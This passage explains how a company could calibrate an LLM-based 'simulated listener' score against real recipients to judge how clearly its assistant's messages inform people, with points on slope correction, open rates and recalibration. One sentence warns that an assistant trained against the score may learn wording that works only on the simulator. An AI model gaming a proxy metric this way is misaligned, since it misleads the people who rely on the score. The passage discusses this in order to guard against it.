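A simulated score is most useful for comparing messages. A company could use it to choose between two drafts, to pick out messages that a person should review, or to notice that a new version of its assistant is less clear. Each use requires evidence that the simulated listener ranks similar messages roughly as people do.

To get that evidence, the company could take 40 messages of the kind its assistant sends and test real recipients on what the messages say, with a control group. It would then run the simulated listener on the same messages, starting from what the recipients believed beforehand. The comparison should use what recipients know, not an observer's opinion of how clear or honest a message looks.

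The company would need to look at more than the simulation's average error. If the simulation is always 15 points too high, subtracting 15 solves the problem. If it exaggerates the differences between messages, the company has to shrink them. With the slope Bean and colleagues found for GPT-4o on the level of care, a 30-point lead for one draft in simulation would mean a lead of about 10 points among people, and perhaps as little as 2. If the slope is near zero, as it was for naming conditions, no correction can help. The company should work out any correction on some messages and test it on the rest.

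Unlike people, the simulated listener also reads every message. Suppose that, after correction, it predicts that 90% of readers will understand that the report is lost, but only 60% of recipients open the email. Then at most about 54% of recipients will learn of the loss from it. The company has to get the open rate from its own mail records.

Predictions about individuals remain imprecise even after calibration. With a correlation of 0.46, the best straight-line correction still leaves a typical error 89% as large as the checker would get by predicting the average change for everyone.

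A calibration can also go out of date. The company should repeat it when changing the model behind the simulated listener or sending messages to a different group of people. The company should also repeat it after training the assistant against the score, because the assistant may have learned wording that works only for the simulated listener.

Suppose the company has done all this and the corrected score for a message is 70%. About seven in ten people in Ana's position would then know that the report is lost. The assistant could reasonably write "she probably knows", but if she has to send the report to a client at five o'clock, it should still ask her to reply.
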